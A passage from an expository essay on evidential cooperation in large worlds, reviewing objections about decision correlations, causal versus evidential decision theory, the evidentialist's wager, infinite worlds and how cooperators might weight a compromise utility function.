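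*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* makes a similar argument. For two agents' decisions to be linked, they must accept compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have come across similar evidence. Humans are erratic in the last two respects. A woman might accept an argument for cooperation from one person and reject the same argument from another, or react differently depending on her mood. If she can reach unconnected conclusions on different days, her decisions seem unlikely to be linked to those of a creature with a different history and different goals.

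The post compares this to evolution. Animals that look and behave the same usually do so because they share an ancestor, and unrelated lineages converge much more rarely. By analogy, agents who decide alike probably do so because they have similar origins, which would also tend to give them similar values.

The fragility of human reasoning is not by itself a problem for ECL. If a change of mood can break the correlation between two versions of the same person, it also lowers her correlation with agents who share her values, and only the ratio between that correlation and her correlation with agents who have different values matters. The objection works only if correlations break more easily between agents with different values. The evolutionary comparison gives some reason to believe this, but it is only an analogy and doesn't indicate how much more easily they break.

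The post concedes that the gains might be large if a person had enough counterparts with other values, even if they were a tiny share of all her counterparts. But a bigger world also has more counterparts who share her values, so it multiplies her losses as well as her gains, and only high leverage could make up for the small share.

The post's other concern is whom to help. If a person does have counterparts with different values, they must have reached the same decision by one of a few narrow routes, which may favour some values over others. Her counterparts could then be quite unlike the average cooperator, so helping the average cooperator might do little for them.

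Two agents who accept EDT may still apply it very differently. One could estimate correlations by rule of thumb and the other by detailed modelling, and they could disagree about whether the same offer is worth making. Finnveden similarly questions whether a human's rough attempt to follow his own proposals is evidence that far more sophisticated agents are following their versions.

Martín Soto objects that the correlations depend on the beliefs of whoever is estimating them. Suppose Alice and Bob are computer programs that can read each other's code, but each is too complex for the other to predict with certainty. Alice notices that they have a similar structure and concludes that they will probably make the same choice. Mathematics fixes what each program will output, so there seems to be no fact about what Bob would have done if Alice had produced a different output. Alice's estimate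 of the correlation therefore reflects how she happens to reason about such cases.

Experience corrects beliefs about what actually happens, but not about offers that nobody makes. Soto imagines Alice considering a commitment that she hopes Bob will match. Her methods lead her to expect that Bob would react badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob's methods lead him to think he would have matched it. They fail to cooperate, neither learns anything that would change their methods, and the same thing could happen repeatedly.

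Alice could occasionally test her beliefs by acting at random, but this might also disrupt cooperation that was going well. Soto leaves open how serious the problem is, since the benefits of cooperating might lead agents to adopt compatible methods.

In Finnveden's condition, each side uses its own estimates, so a disagreement can prevent a deal. If Bob's side in the paperclip example estimated its correlation with Alice's side at 2 points instead of 10, the product would fall from 1.5 to 0.3, and no terms would appeal to both sides, however confident Alice's side was.

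### What agents with different goals could share

Oesterheld doubts that people are correlated only with near-copies of themselves, because decision theories as we now understand them are compatible with a very large range of minds. An agent who follows EDT can estimate probabilities in many ways and can have any values. Decision procedure and values can therefore vary separately, and some agents with other goals should reason much as we do.

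This is a good answer to the claim that the decisions of agents with different values are uncorrelated. It doesn't establish that the correlation is a third, or even a hundredth, of the correlation among agents who share values, and Oesterheld acknowledges that definite conclusions are hard to draw without an agreed theory. But separating values from reasoning also helps his case in another way. Agents who evolved elsewhere and happen to share a person's values may think no more like her than anyone else does. If most agents who share her values are like this, her correlation with them could be quite low too.

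Comparing decisions is also difficult because agents in different circumstances have different options. Nguyen and Aldred imagine a partner who can pay $1 to give us $10, give us $1 at no cost, or give us nothing. We might regard the free gift of $1 as the default, while our partner thinks the default is to give nothing. We would then disagree with our partner about what counts as cooperating, and so about which choices match.

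Finnveden's solution, like Gloor's in the previous section, is to look for a correlation between methods of deciding. In this method, an agent looks for a joint plan that assigns actions to everyone and that each participant expects to serve their own values better than acting alone would, then carries out her part. Since the method is the same whatever her goals or situation, her decision to use it is plausibly good evidence that others are using it too.

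Nguyen and Aldred suggest a simpler approach, committing from now on to benefit the combined values of one's fellow cooperators. They are optimistic that many kinds of agents would naturally think of this commitment, can really make it, and are in reasonably similar situations when they consider it. If so, one person's commitment is evidence that others are committing too, even if their later actions are very different. Nguyen and Aldred accept that uncertainty about what to do makes ECL less valuable, but doubt that it makes ECL irrelevant. They also mention unpublished work that reaches the opposite conclusion.

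A commenter on Nguyen and Aldred's post doubts that such a commitment is possible, because sincerely intending to help others does not ensure that one will later do so. Suppose a person later has a chance to do a lot for other values by doing somewhat less for her own. Her choice then is most directly evidence about agents who face a similar concrete choice, and it is unclear whether it is also evidence about agents who once considered the abstract commitment. She could instead try to change her inclinations, for example by spending time among people with different values. But the more specific her method, the fewer distant agents face a similar decision. If this is right, abstract commitments produce wide correlations only for agents who can bind themselves, and it is doubtful that humans can.

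There is also a problem with Finnveden's method when two agents would do better by leaving out a third, and he illustrates it with a game of his own:

- The first player can take $1 from herself and $1 from the third player to give the second player $3.
- The second player can take $1 from herself and $1 from the third player to give the first player $3.
- The third player can spend $1 to give $1 to each of the others.

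If the first two cooperate, each gains $2 and the third loses $2. If all three cooperate, the first two gain $3 each and the third loses $3. The total gain across all three is then $3, which is not enough to give the first two at least $2 each and also spare the third a loss. The first two can therefore argue that they need to be correlated only with each other. The third would prefer that nobody cooperated, so the prospect of general cooperation gives her no reason to join. She may still have a reason to help if she thinks the others will cooperate anyway and sees her help as evidence that they will partly compensate her. Finnveden does not know how to build that reasoning into a general method.

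Nguyen and Aldred allow that agents may fall into separate clusters, with correlations inside each cluster but not between them. One agent's choice could also be evidence about another's without the reverse being true. Suppose that Alice's choice is evidence for her about Bob's, Bob's is evidence for him about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence for him about Alice's. They think Alice should help Charlie, whose choice is evidence about hers. If everyone follows this rule, Bob helps Alice, and her choice to help Charlie is evidence that Bob will help her.

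Such one-way relations can arise because agents have different information. A distant superintelligence that already knew what we had done could not treat its own choice as evidence about ours. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* notes that some kinds of evidence predictably shrink an agent's estimated correlations, while others leave them unchanged on average.

Finnveden has also asked whether human choices are analogous to those of AI systems. In *Asymmetric ECL*, he considers someone who favours EDT and believes that many AI systems follow it but that almost nobody does before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything humans can. She might think her choice is better evidence about the average AI than about the average actor of her own time.

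The AI systems, however, would doubt that their choices were evidence about the many people who do not follow EDT. Suppose that she has a correlation of 5 points with AI systems and 1 point with people who share her values, while the AI systems have a correlation of 50 points with one another and 1 point with people like her. Her ratio is then 5 and theirs is 0.02, which multiply to 0.1. A deal would be possible only if the two leverages multiplied to more than 10.

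Some supporters have guessed how much difference ECL should make in practice. Finnveden, in *Implications of ECL*, guesses that ECL makes influencing how AI might benefit or harm alien civilisations 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. This guess depends on his intuition that we would care a little about alien values even without ECL. Nguyen and Aldred report that Oesterheld considers acting on ECL roughly as good for his own values as multiplying by 1.5 to 5 both his resources and those of agents who share his values and whose choices are strongly correlated with his. These figures are personal judgements, because nobody has measured the correlations they depend on.

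### Whether cooperating could make others defect

The argument so far assumes that one person's cooperation is never evidence against someone else's. If it were, a person who helped would give something up and also have evidence that others were giving her less. Oesterheld finds such a negative correlation implausible. Suppose you think that 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered ECL cooperate, and you then learn that one agent chosen at random does. You would raise your estimate a little. If that agent were negatively correlated with the others, you would have to lower it. A few eccentrics may reason as we do and then do the opposite, but evolution is unlikely to produce many of them.

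An agent might want to alter herself so that she does the opposite of everyone else, defecting when they cooperate. Oesterheld sees several obstacles. The agent would have to find out what the others were doing, and she would have to cooperate whenever they defected. If her decisions were uncorrelated with theirs to begin with, she would gain nothing by the change, since she could simply defect. If her decisions were positively correlated with theirs, altering herself would be evidence that the others were doing the same, and so that there was more defection overall.

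Negative correlation also has a mathematical limit. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. Three agents therefore cannot all act opposite to one another, although any number can all act alike.

To make this precise, count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The covariance of two agents' choices measures how far they vary together. It equals the amount by which one agent's cooperation raises the probability of the other's, multiplied by the variance of the first agent's choice, which is at most 1/4. Among n agents, the variance of the total number of cooperators is the sum of the n individual variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, counting each pair in both directions. Since this total cannot be negative, the average covariance c must satisfy:

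n/4 + n(n − 1)c ≥ 0, so c ≥ −1/(4(n − 1))

The average covariance between two agents' choices can be as high as 1/4, when all the agents choose alike and are as likely to cooperate as to defect. It cannot be lower than −1/8 with three agents, or about −0.00000000025 with a billion. Among a billion agents, an average agent's covariances with all the others therefore add up to between −1/4 and about 250 million. Oesterheld suggests that someone who is unsure of the sign should act as if it is positive, because far more is at stake if it is. He adds that this depends on how likely that person thinks the various possibilities are.

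The limit applies only to the average over all pairs, so it does little to constrain the correlation between agents with different values. Take two groups of two agents each, where members of the same group always choose alike and the two groups always choose differently. The covariance is 1/4 for the two pairs within groups and −1/4 for the four pairs across them. The average is −1/12, exactly the limit for four agents. The same arrangement is possible with two groups of half a billion. The limit therefore allows the worst pattern for ECL, in which agents are perfectly correlated with those who share their values and perfectly anticorrelated with those who don't. Oesterheld's example of the randomly chosen cooperator is a better reason to doubt that such a pattern exists. But even if the correlation between agents with different values is positive, the argument for ECL can fail if that correlation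 is weak and the correlation among agents who share values is much stronger.

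## Objections from causal decision theory and from infinite worlds

A causal decision theorist can accept every figure in the previous section and still refuse to help. In the example of two groups of a billion agents, helping takes 1 unit from the helper's own values and gives 3 to the other group's. If m members of the other group and k other members of her own group help, her values get 3m − k units when she keeps her resources for them and 3m − k − 1 when she helps. That 1 unit was negligible in the evidential calculation, where the gains and losses were tens of millions. The causal theorist decides on that unit alone, because it is the only part of her total that her act affects.

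She does not know m or k, but refusing is better by 1 unit whatever they are, because the other agents make their choices in places she cannot affect. A friend who could see the whole universe and wanted her values to prosper would advise her not to help, whatever the friend saw.

Helping would still be good news, since it would suggest that m is large. The causal theorist answers that an act can be good news without doing any good. For example, someone who never goes to the doctor hears less bad news about her health, but avoiding the doctor doesn't make her healthier.

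Evidentialists can point out in reply that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem get far more money on average than people who take both. Causal theorists respond that the predictor rewards a way of thinking, and that someone who finds the opaque box empty could not have filled it by leaving the $1,000 behind.

A better reply is to question the phrase "whatever they are". Oesterheld considers an agent playing a donation game against nineteen exact copies of herself. If the copies decide deterministically, they must choose as she does, so she cannot defect while they all cooperate, which is the outcome that makes defection attractive. This is persuasive for exact copies. But when the other agents merely resemble her, any combination of choices could occur, and the reply amounts only to the claim that some combinations are more likely than others, which the causal theorist already accepts.

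CDT also gives some odd advice. In a 2007 example from the philosopher Andy Egan, a man can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like a world without psychopaths, but he would rather live with them than die, and he believes that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it cannot turn him into one, so if he starts out confident that he isn't one, by simple causal reasoning he should press, which seems reckless. Some causal theorists answer that his confidence should fall as he finds himself inclined to press, and that a careful version of CDT would take this into account.

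No experiment could decide between the theories. Oesterheld quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that they disagree about the consequences of choices nobody makes. Suppose a woman cooperates with her copy and wins money. The evidentialist thinks she chose well, while the causal theorist says she would have won more by defecting, because the copy would have cooperated anyway. Both expected what happened. Statistics don't help either. If two similar agents always cooperate, neither choice ever varies, so their record shows no correlation. The correlation in ECL concerns what an agent should believe before she decides.

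Natural selection cannot settle the dispute either. Oesterheld imagines a planet where creatures play donation games with near-copies of themselves and reproduce in proportion to their winnings. Creatures that cooperate with their own kind would eventually outnumber those that always defect. A causal decision theorist can agree that creatures benefit from belonging to a cooperative kind and still hold that each creature would have done better by defecting.

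Philosophers are divided on Newcomb's problem. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020 and reported on the survey in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.03% of the 1,071 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and 30.81% gave some other answer. A few endorsed more than one answer. A further 714, or 40% of everyone surveyed, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. In an earlier survey that Oesterheld cites, specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both boxes. These figures are only a rough guide to opinion on ECL, because a philosopher might trust a nearly infallible predictor and still see no reason to cooperate with strangers who only slightly resemble her.

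### The chewing-gum problem

The smoking lesion is one of several medical examples that critics use against EDT. In another, which is by Yudkowsky and which Oesterheld discusses, a study finds that people who chew gum are much more likely to die of throat abscesses before they are fifty. A second study finds that a gene called CGTA makes people prone to abscesses and also inclined to chew gum. It reports these death rates:

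| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
| Does not chew gum | 99% | 11% |

Chewing gum lowers the risk in both columns, because it helps to kill the bacteria that form abscesses. But most people who chew gum have the gene. Suppose that 95% of chewers have it and 5% of non-chewers do. The overall death rate is then 0.95 × 89 + 0.05 × 8 = 85% among chewers and 0.05 × 99 + 0.95 × 11 = 15% among non-chewers. (Yudkowsky gives overall rates of 90% and 10%, which are slightly too extreme to fit his table.)

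Someone who went by the overall rates would avoid gum, even though gum would protect her whether or not she had the gene. A causal theorist can say that ECL repeats her mistake, because helping strangers is a sign of a friendlier universe in the same way that avoiding gum is a sign of a better gene.

Oesterheld's first reply relies on the distinction FDT draws in the smoking case. The gene causes people to chew gum, whereas similar reasoners choose alike because they follow the same procedure. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, recommends both chewing the gum and cooperating with similar reasoners, and so does a version of CDT by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

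This reply keeps the cooperation but gives up plain EDT, and ECL may have fewer partners as a result. Twins run the same decision procedure, but a person and an alien run procedures that are at best partly alike, and it is unclear when partial similarity makes one decision depend on the same reasoning as another. Oesterheld finds it difficult to state general principles for how decisions correlate, and suspects there is no simple solution.

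His other reply keeps EDT. The people in the first study presumably did not know that gum protects against abscesses, so the gene probably worked by making them crave gum. A woman who has read both studies can check whether she has the craving. Suppose she does and concludes that she has a 90% chance of carrying the gene. Her decision gives her no further evidence about the gene, so the chance stays at 90% whether or not she chews. Her risk of death is then 0.9 × 89 + 0.1 × 8 = 80.9% if she chews and 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 11 = 90.2% if she does not, so under EDT she should chew. Oesterheld compares this to finding a wet lawn when you know the sprinkler has been on. The wet grass is then no evidence of rain, because the sprinkler explains it.

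Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, and it could also undermine evidential cooperation. If a person's inclinations already tell her everything her choice could about a gene, perhaps they also tell her everything it could about distant agents. Cooperating would then give her no further evidence about them, and an evidential reasoner would defect. Some philosophers have developed the defence to bring EDT closer to CDT. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) examines a recent attempt by Huttegger and argues that it cannot reconcile the two theories without further, questionable assumptions. The attempt runs into trouble over Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which a man tries to escape Death, who has predicted which city he will choose.

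Defenders of ECL who rely on this reply therefore need it to work in cases involving genes and fail in cases involving other reasoners. They have some grounds for expecting this, because a craving exists before a person starts to think, whereas what she shares with similar reasoners is the thinking itself, and she doesn't know where it will lead until she has finished. But as she gets closer to a decision, she has less left to learn from making it.

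### Commitments a causal theorist could make

Causal theorists can accept a limited form of ECL. Oesterheld imagines that a perfect predictor will copy you tonight, and that tomorrow you and your nineteen copies will play the donation game for a thousand times the usual stakes. If you are all causal reasoners and do nothing to prepare, you will all defect and get $5,000 each. But today you can still affect what every copy will do, because they will inherit your state of mind. If you can bind yourself to cooperate, perhaps by self-hypnosis, each of you will get $38,000.

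Instead of preparing for each such game separately, a causal theorist could adopt a general rule now. From then on, she would do whatever she would have committed to doing at the moment she adopted the rule. The rule covers only copies of her and predictions about her made after that moment, so it does not extend to aliens or anyone else whose way of thinking she has never influenced.

If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, though, a causal decision theorist who commits to cooperating today could cause a vast number of her future selves, in different branches, to cooperate with one another. Oesterheld concludes that a weaker version of his argument applies to her too.

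It may be much weaker, since near-copies have little to trade. Her future selves' values might drift apart over thirty years, but her present self chooses the commitment. If she now cares only about reducing suffering, she would rather bind all her future selves to that goal than let them pursue whatever they later want. She would commit them to a compromise only if she already cared about satisfying their later values.

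### The evidentialist's wager

A causal theorist might also cooperate because she could be wrong about decision theory. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), MacAskill, Vallinder, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues argue that an altruist should usually follow EDT even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with doses of a life-saving cure. One box holds one dose. The other holds ten if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise.

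- On EDT, one box is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and both are worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1, so taking one box is better by 8.8 lives.
- On CDT, taking both boxes is better by 1 life.

Suppose the agent gives EDT a 1% chance of being correct and CDT 99%, and weights the stakes on each theory by these probabilities. The case for one box comes to 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and the case for both comes to 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so she takes both. Now suppose that many other agents face similar boxes, and that her taking one box makes each of them one percentage point more likely to do the same. This doesn't change the stakes on CDT, but on EDT each of these agents adds 0.088 lives. With 1,025 of them, the stakes on EDT reach 99 lives, and 0.01 × 99 = 0.99, which equals the case for both boxes. With any more agents, she takes one box. MacAskill and colleagues consider these numbers conservative, since by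 one estimate Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives.

The wager gives more weight to whatever EDT recommends, so it favours ECL only if EDT does. In the two-group example, an agent whose correlation is 2 points within her group and 1 point across groups expects a net gain of 10 million units from helping, while giving up 1 unit herself. A credence in EDT of about one in ten million would be enough for her to help. But if her correlation within her group is 5 points, she expects a net loss of 20 million units, and the wager gives her a further reason to refuse.

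It is also debatable whether anyone should weigh decision theories in this way rather than follow the one she believes. MacAskill and colleagues argue for weighing them with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty. CDT is indifferent between taking one box and taking both, while EDT strongly favours taking one. Even someone who is 90% confident in CDT has nothing to lose by taking one box, so it seems she should. They also imagine a book from the distant future that reveals the correct decision theory and costs $5 to read. The fee is a waste on either theory, because each already implies what she should do, but with lives at stake it would seem reckless not to buy the book.

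This argument leads to a regress. Someone who is unsure which decision theory is correct should also be unsure how to act under that uncertainty. One rival rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be correct. She needs another rule to choose between the rules, and she may be unsure about that one too, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume that it has some solution.

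The calculation also needs a common scale for comparing the stakes under the two theories. Rival moral theories often lack one, but MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is easier here. EDT and CDT agree on how good each outcome is and differ only in the probabilities they use, so one scale of value can serve for both.

A critic might say that this scale unfairly favours some moral views over others. If we set it so that the view that total welfare matters and the view that average welfare matters agree about a world with one person, then in a world of n people, an extra unit of welfare for everybody counts n times as much on the total view as on the average view, so the total view would nearly always prevail.

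MacAskill and colleagues answer that their scale does not always favour EDT. In their example, an agent chooses between two boxes whose contents go to charity. One holds $10,000 and the other may hold $20,000, so the stakes are $10,000 on CDT and $9,600 on EDT. She has an evil twin who always chooses as she does, and whose boxes hold half as much. He gives his money to an organisation that undoes her charity's work, dollar for dollar. His choices cancel half the stakes on EDT, leaving $4,800, but do not change the stakes on CDT. MacAskill and colleagues admit that such cases are rare, so most of the critic's complaint still stands.

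Another worry is fanaticism, the tendency of high-stakes theories to take over a decision however unlikely they are. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) raises this objection to weighing moral theories by their expected value, and proposes alternatives that treat the problem like combining the welfare of a society's members. The wager is open to the same objection. In the medicine example, an agent who gave EDT a one-in-a-million chance would still have to follow it if there were about 11.4 million weakly correlated agents. The worry is less serious for an agent who finds EDT more plausible. An agent with a credence above about 10% in EDT should take one box even if nobody else exists, and the split among philosophers makes it hard to justify being nearly certain of CDT.

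### Infinitely many agents

If the universe is infinite, infinitely many exact copies of the agent face the same boxes. Together they save infinitely many lives whether they all take one box or all take both. In the standard arithmetic of infinite quantities the two totals are equal, so EDT seems to give her no reason to prefer either act.

CDT has a similar problem, because a single agent who saves ten lives adds nothing to an infinite total. Anyone who wants to add up value across the whole universe must deal with this, but proponents of ECL will find it harder to ignore, because infinite space is one of the main reasons to expect a large world.

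The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed one repair, which compares the value in two worlds inside a sphere that is centred on the agent and grows without limit. One world is better than another if, beyond some size, the sphere always contains more value in the first. When the sphere contains m copies of the agent, they save 10m lives by taking one box and m by taking both, so the world where they take one box is better. Frank Arntzenius adapted the rule to compare acts by the expected value inside the sphere.

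MacAskill and colleagues show that the wager succeeds on this rule. As the sphere grows, the stakes on EDT increase without limit while those on CDT stay the same. Any credence in EDT above zero is then enough, whatever fixed exchange rate one uses to compare stakes between the theories. This makes the wager look worse to anyone worried about fanaticism.

The rule also makes the value of a world depend on where people are. Suppose that infinitely many agents choose as she does and infinitely many do the opposite. If the sphere always contains two agents who choose as she does for each one who does the opposite, then every three agents save 21 lives between them if she takes one box and 12 if she takes both. If the same people are rearranged so that the proportions are reversed, the figures become 12 and 21. Under the rule she should then take both boxes, although nobody's welfare has changed.

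This conflicts with the Pareto principle, which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both. The philosopher Amanda Askell has shown that anyone who accepts this principle and some other plausible assumptions must also accept that many infinite worlds cannot be compared. MacAskill and colleagues therefore conclude only that people who want to avoid widespread incomparability will probably hold a view that supports the wager.

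The same difficulty affects ECL's calculations. Whether helping is worthwhile depends partly on how common each set of values is, and an infinite population has no definite proportions until someone chooses an order in which to count its members. Treutlein avoids adding up infinite totals by working with the probability that another agent has a given set of values, but this approach still needs a basis for assigning that probability.

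Other proposed solutions also have problems. Nick Bostrom has suggested using hyperreal numbers, an extension of ordinary numbers in which one infinite total can be ten times another. This would support the wager too, although Arntzenius has raised difficulties for it. Giving less weight to more distant events can keep the totals finite, but if the weight fell steeply with distance, the benefits of ECL would count for little, because they come from very far away. Oesterheld has no solution to these problems, but he expects that one would preserve most conclusions from the finite case.

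The view that every possible world is real would give ECL more partners than any other hypothesis, but it may also remove any reason to cooperate with them. If everything that can happen does happen somewhere, then it happens whatever anyone does, and no act seems better than any other. Giving some worlds more weight than others would help only if a person's choice were evidence about what happens in the worlds with more weight.

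### Confidence without an accepted theory

In 2026, a commenter on Tom Davidson's forum post *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* argued that we cannot be very sure acausal trade is real, because it cannot be derived from any formal decision theory that is free of clearly serious flaws. The commenter added that even if such trade is possible, other civilisations might not accept a theory that recommends it, or we might have nothing they want.

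A commenter in the thread compared this to ethics, where people know that murder is wrong without having a complete moral theory. The comparison is weak, because moral theories largely agree about murder, while decision theories disagree about whether evidence of distant choices is a reason to act. The commenter's stronger argument was that EDT and UDT both seem to support acausal trade, and even CDT allows some trade through simulation, so acausal trade would take place as long as some powerful agents followed one of these theories.

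The sceptic doubted that anyone has explored the possible theories well enough to be confident even of that. For the first half-century of decision theory, nobody thought updatelessness worth investigating, and people are bad at finding flaws in their favourite philosophical ideas.

This is a good reason for caution about which theory is correct. It is a weaker objection to the claim that acausal trade happens somewhere, because agents can act on a mistaken theory, and in a large enough world some of them probably do. But the existence of such agents would not give a causal theorist a reason to take part in ECL. Even if she knew that distant cooperators were serving her values, she would still lose 1 unit by helping theirs, and her help would not change what they do.

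## What the cooperators would agree to maximise

An agent who decides to take part in ECL still has to work out what to do. When everyone faces the same choice, as in the donation game, "cooperate" is a complete instruction. Oesterheld uses a game about cake to show that it can be incomplete even in a simple case. Three players, here called Ann, Beth and Cara, reason alike, and each cares only about how much cake she ends up with. They can send one another any part of what they own, but they cannot talk.

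| Player | Owns | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | Value of what she owns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Beth | 3 vanilla | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Cara | 1 strawberry | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose Ann ended up with three vanilla cakes, Beth with one strawberry and Cara with one of each. Their totals would be 6, 4 and 2, so all of them would gain. If Cara then gave Beth half of her strawberry cake, the totals would be 6, 6 and 1.5, and all three would still be better off than when they started. Beth and Cara would each like that half-cake, but nobody can propose a division. If the players act on different divisions, some may do worse than if they had kept their own cake.

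The cooperators face a bargaining problem but cannot negotiate. Treutlein suggests that they look for a Schelling point, an option that people who cannot communicate choose because it stands out. A division that follows from a few plausible principles is a good candidate, because other reasoners may find the same principles. He acknowledges that this is an informal judgement about psychology and that no theorem supports it.

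### A weighted sum of everyone's values

Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators adopt a compromise utility function, a weighted sum of their values that each of them maximises locally:

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

Here u₁ to uₙ are the cooperators' utility functions and the λs are their weights. The argument for a sum comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each cooperator ranks gambles by expected utility, and that the compromise is also a utility function used to rank gambles in this way. Suppose also that whenever every cooperator likes one gamble at least as much as another, it has at least as high an expected utility under the compromise function. Then the compromise function must be a weighted sum of the cooperators' utility functions. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and even someone who gives all the weight to her own values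 satisfies its conditions.

Oesterheld argues that cooperators should not favour their own values. Suppose Alice and Bob each count their own values twice as heavily as the other's. Alice then refuses to give up 10 units so that Bob gains 15, because his 15 count as only 7.5 to her, and Bob refuses to do the same for Alice. If both had accepted, each would have gained 5. Oesterheld had no general proof that such unequal weighting wastes gains, but Treutlein proves it for a large class of cases. When trade-offs are smooth, cooperators who maximise different weighted sums always miss some deal that would benefit them all.

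His proof assumes that values are additively separable, meaning that the value an agent gets from one region does not depend on what happens in any other. This holds for someone who wants as much happiness as possible, but not for someone who cares about average happiness, or who wants a certain theorem proved at least once, since a second proof adds nothing. If all the cooperators' values are separable, so is their weighted sum, and each can maximise it in her own region without knowing exactly what the others are doing.

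Without separability, agreeing on the goal may not be enough. In another game that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, twenty people who cannot communicate each choose whether to send a telegram. If exactly five send one, those five get a billion dollars each; otherwise nobody gets anything. All twenty want five telegrams to be sent, but this gives none of them a reason to be one of the five. The best they can do is each send a telegram with probability 1/4, which succeeds about 20% of the time.

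The cake game has separable values, but weights alone do not solve it either. Unless there is an exact tie, each flavour goes entirely to the player with the highest weighted value for it, so at least one of the three players gets no cake. Weights of 2 for Ann, 1 for Beth and 4 for Cara produce ties. A strawberry cake then counts for 4 if Beth or Cara has it, and a vanilla cake counts for 4 if Ann or Cara has it. The total reaches its maximum of 24 if Cara gets all six cakes, but also if Beth gets all the strawberry cakes and Ann all the vanilla ones. The difficulty arises because each extra cake is worth as much to a player as the last. With diminishing returns, usually only one division maximises a weighted sum.

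### The problem of scale

Multiplying an agent's utility function by 100 doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it makes her count for 100 times as much in a sum of utilities. Choosing weights therefore means choosing a scale for each cooperator's utility function.

One method sets each agent's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Oesterheld objects that a millionaire who compromised with a beggar on these terms would devote half of her resources to the beggar's wishes and get little back. The method can favour one side even when the agents are equally powerful. If one of them cares mostly about an ideal that is almost never attainable, ordinary choices barely change his score, so the compromise will usually serve an agent whose wishes are easier to achieve.

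Oesterheld would prefer a compromise that is equally good for everyone, and he thinks variance normalisation is a promising way to reach one. It rescales the utility functions so that each has the same variance across the possible outcomes. Owen Cotton-Barratt has shown that, under certain assumptions, this gives all parties equal voting power.

Treutlein answers with a counterexample. Alice can give up 1 unit to provide Bob with 3. Bob can either carry on as he is or do something that loses him 1 unit and Alice 3. Their utilities have the same variance across the four possible outcomes, so the normalised sum counts them equally. The sum is highest when Alice gives up her unit and Bob carries on, which leaves Alice 1 unit worse off than with no compromise. Treutlein concludes that cooperators should require that a deal benefit everyone. His example is extreme, because Bob can do nothing to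 benefit Alice and so no deal could either. It shows that variance normalisation can fail, but he leaves open how often it would fail among agents who have something to trade.

Whether everyone gains can also depend on when they choose the weights. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a distant machine will make only strawberry cakes or only vanilla ones. Alice values a strawberry cake at 2 and a vanilla one at 1, and Bob has the opposite tastes. Each will be able to press a button once, either to get one cake or to send the other person 1.2 cakes. Suppose both flavours are equally likely.

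- If they serve themselves, each gets 2 or 1 depending on the flavour, or 1.5 on average.
- If they settle on equal weights before they know the flavour, all the cake goes to whoever likes it more. That person gets 4.4 and the other gets nothing, an average of 2.2 each.
- If they wait until they know the flavour, the one who dislikes it will no longer accept equal weights. Doubling that person's weight makes each of them send cake to the other. They then get 1.2 and 2.4, an average of 1.8.

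The cooperators do best by committing early and keeping to the deal even when it turns out badly for one of them. Oesterheld therefore favours updateless weights, which reflect what the cooperators would have accepted before learning their own positions. He doubts that new information would change the weights much in practice, because a cooperator would need to know a lot about other worlds to learn that a compromise is bad for its values overall.

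### Types, beliefs and gains from trade

To find out who gains from a deal, Treutlein sorts agents into types. An agent's type covers both what she values and what she is able to do. Each agent knows her own type and has beliefs about everyone else's. Write p(s | t) for the probability that an agent of type t gives to another agent's being of type s, and u(s→t) for the value, by the standards of type t, of what one agent of type s does. With n agents in all, an agent of type t expects:

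EU(t) = u(t→t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(s | t) × u(s→t)

The sum runs over every type s, including her own. The first term is what she does for herself, and the rest is what she expects from the other n − 1 agents.

Now compare a deal with a world in which everyone serves their own values. Let Δ(s→t) be the change in u(s→t) that the deal brings about. An agent of type t gains if:

Δ(t→t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(s | t) × Δ(s→t) > 0

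As before, the gains come from other types and the losses from her own type, and in a large world the first term hardly matters. The earlier two-group calculation was a special case of this condition, with correlations in place of beliefs about types. Treutlein shows that doubt about whether others reason in the right way works like doubt about whether they exist. If only a tenth of some type are similar enough to cooperate, that type gets a tenth of the weight it would otherwise get.

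The number of agents matters when it is small. In one of Treutlein's examples, there are two equally likely types, and each agent can produce either 3 units for her own type alone or 2 units for each type. With two agents, each gets 2 + 2 = 4 if both cooperate, and an expected 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5 if both produce only for their own type. With ten agents, each gets 2 + 9 × 2 = 20 if all cooperate, and an expected 3 + 9 × ½ × 3 = 16.5 if all produce only for their own type.

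The model assumes that all agents start with the same probabilities for the various types, and that their probabilities now differ only because each has learned her own type. It also assumes that everyone knows this about everyone else. Treutlein calls these assumptions unrealistic, especially for humans, and is unsure how much of ECL would still hold without them.

### Choosing one deal among many

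Many deals usually meet the condition for gains. Treutlein prefers to choose between them using the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would have had without a deal.

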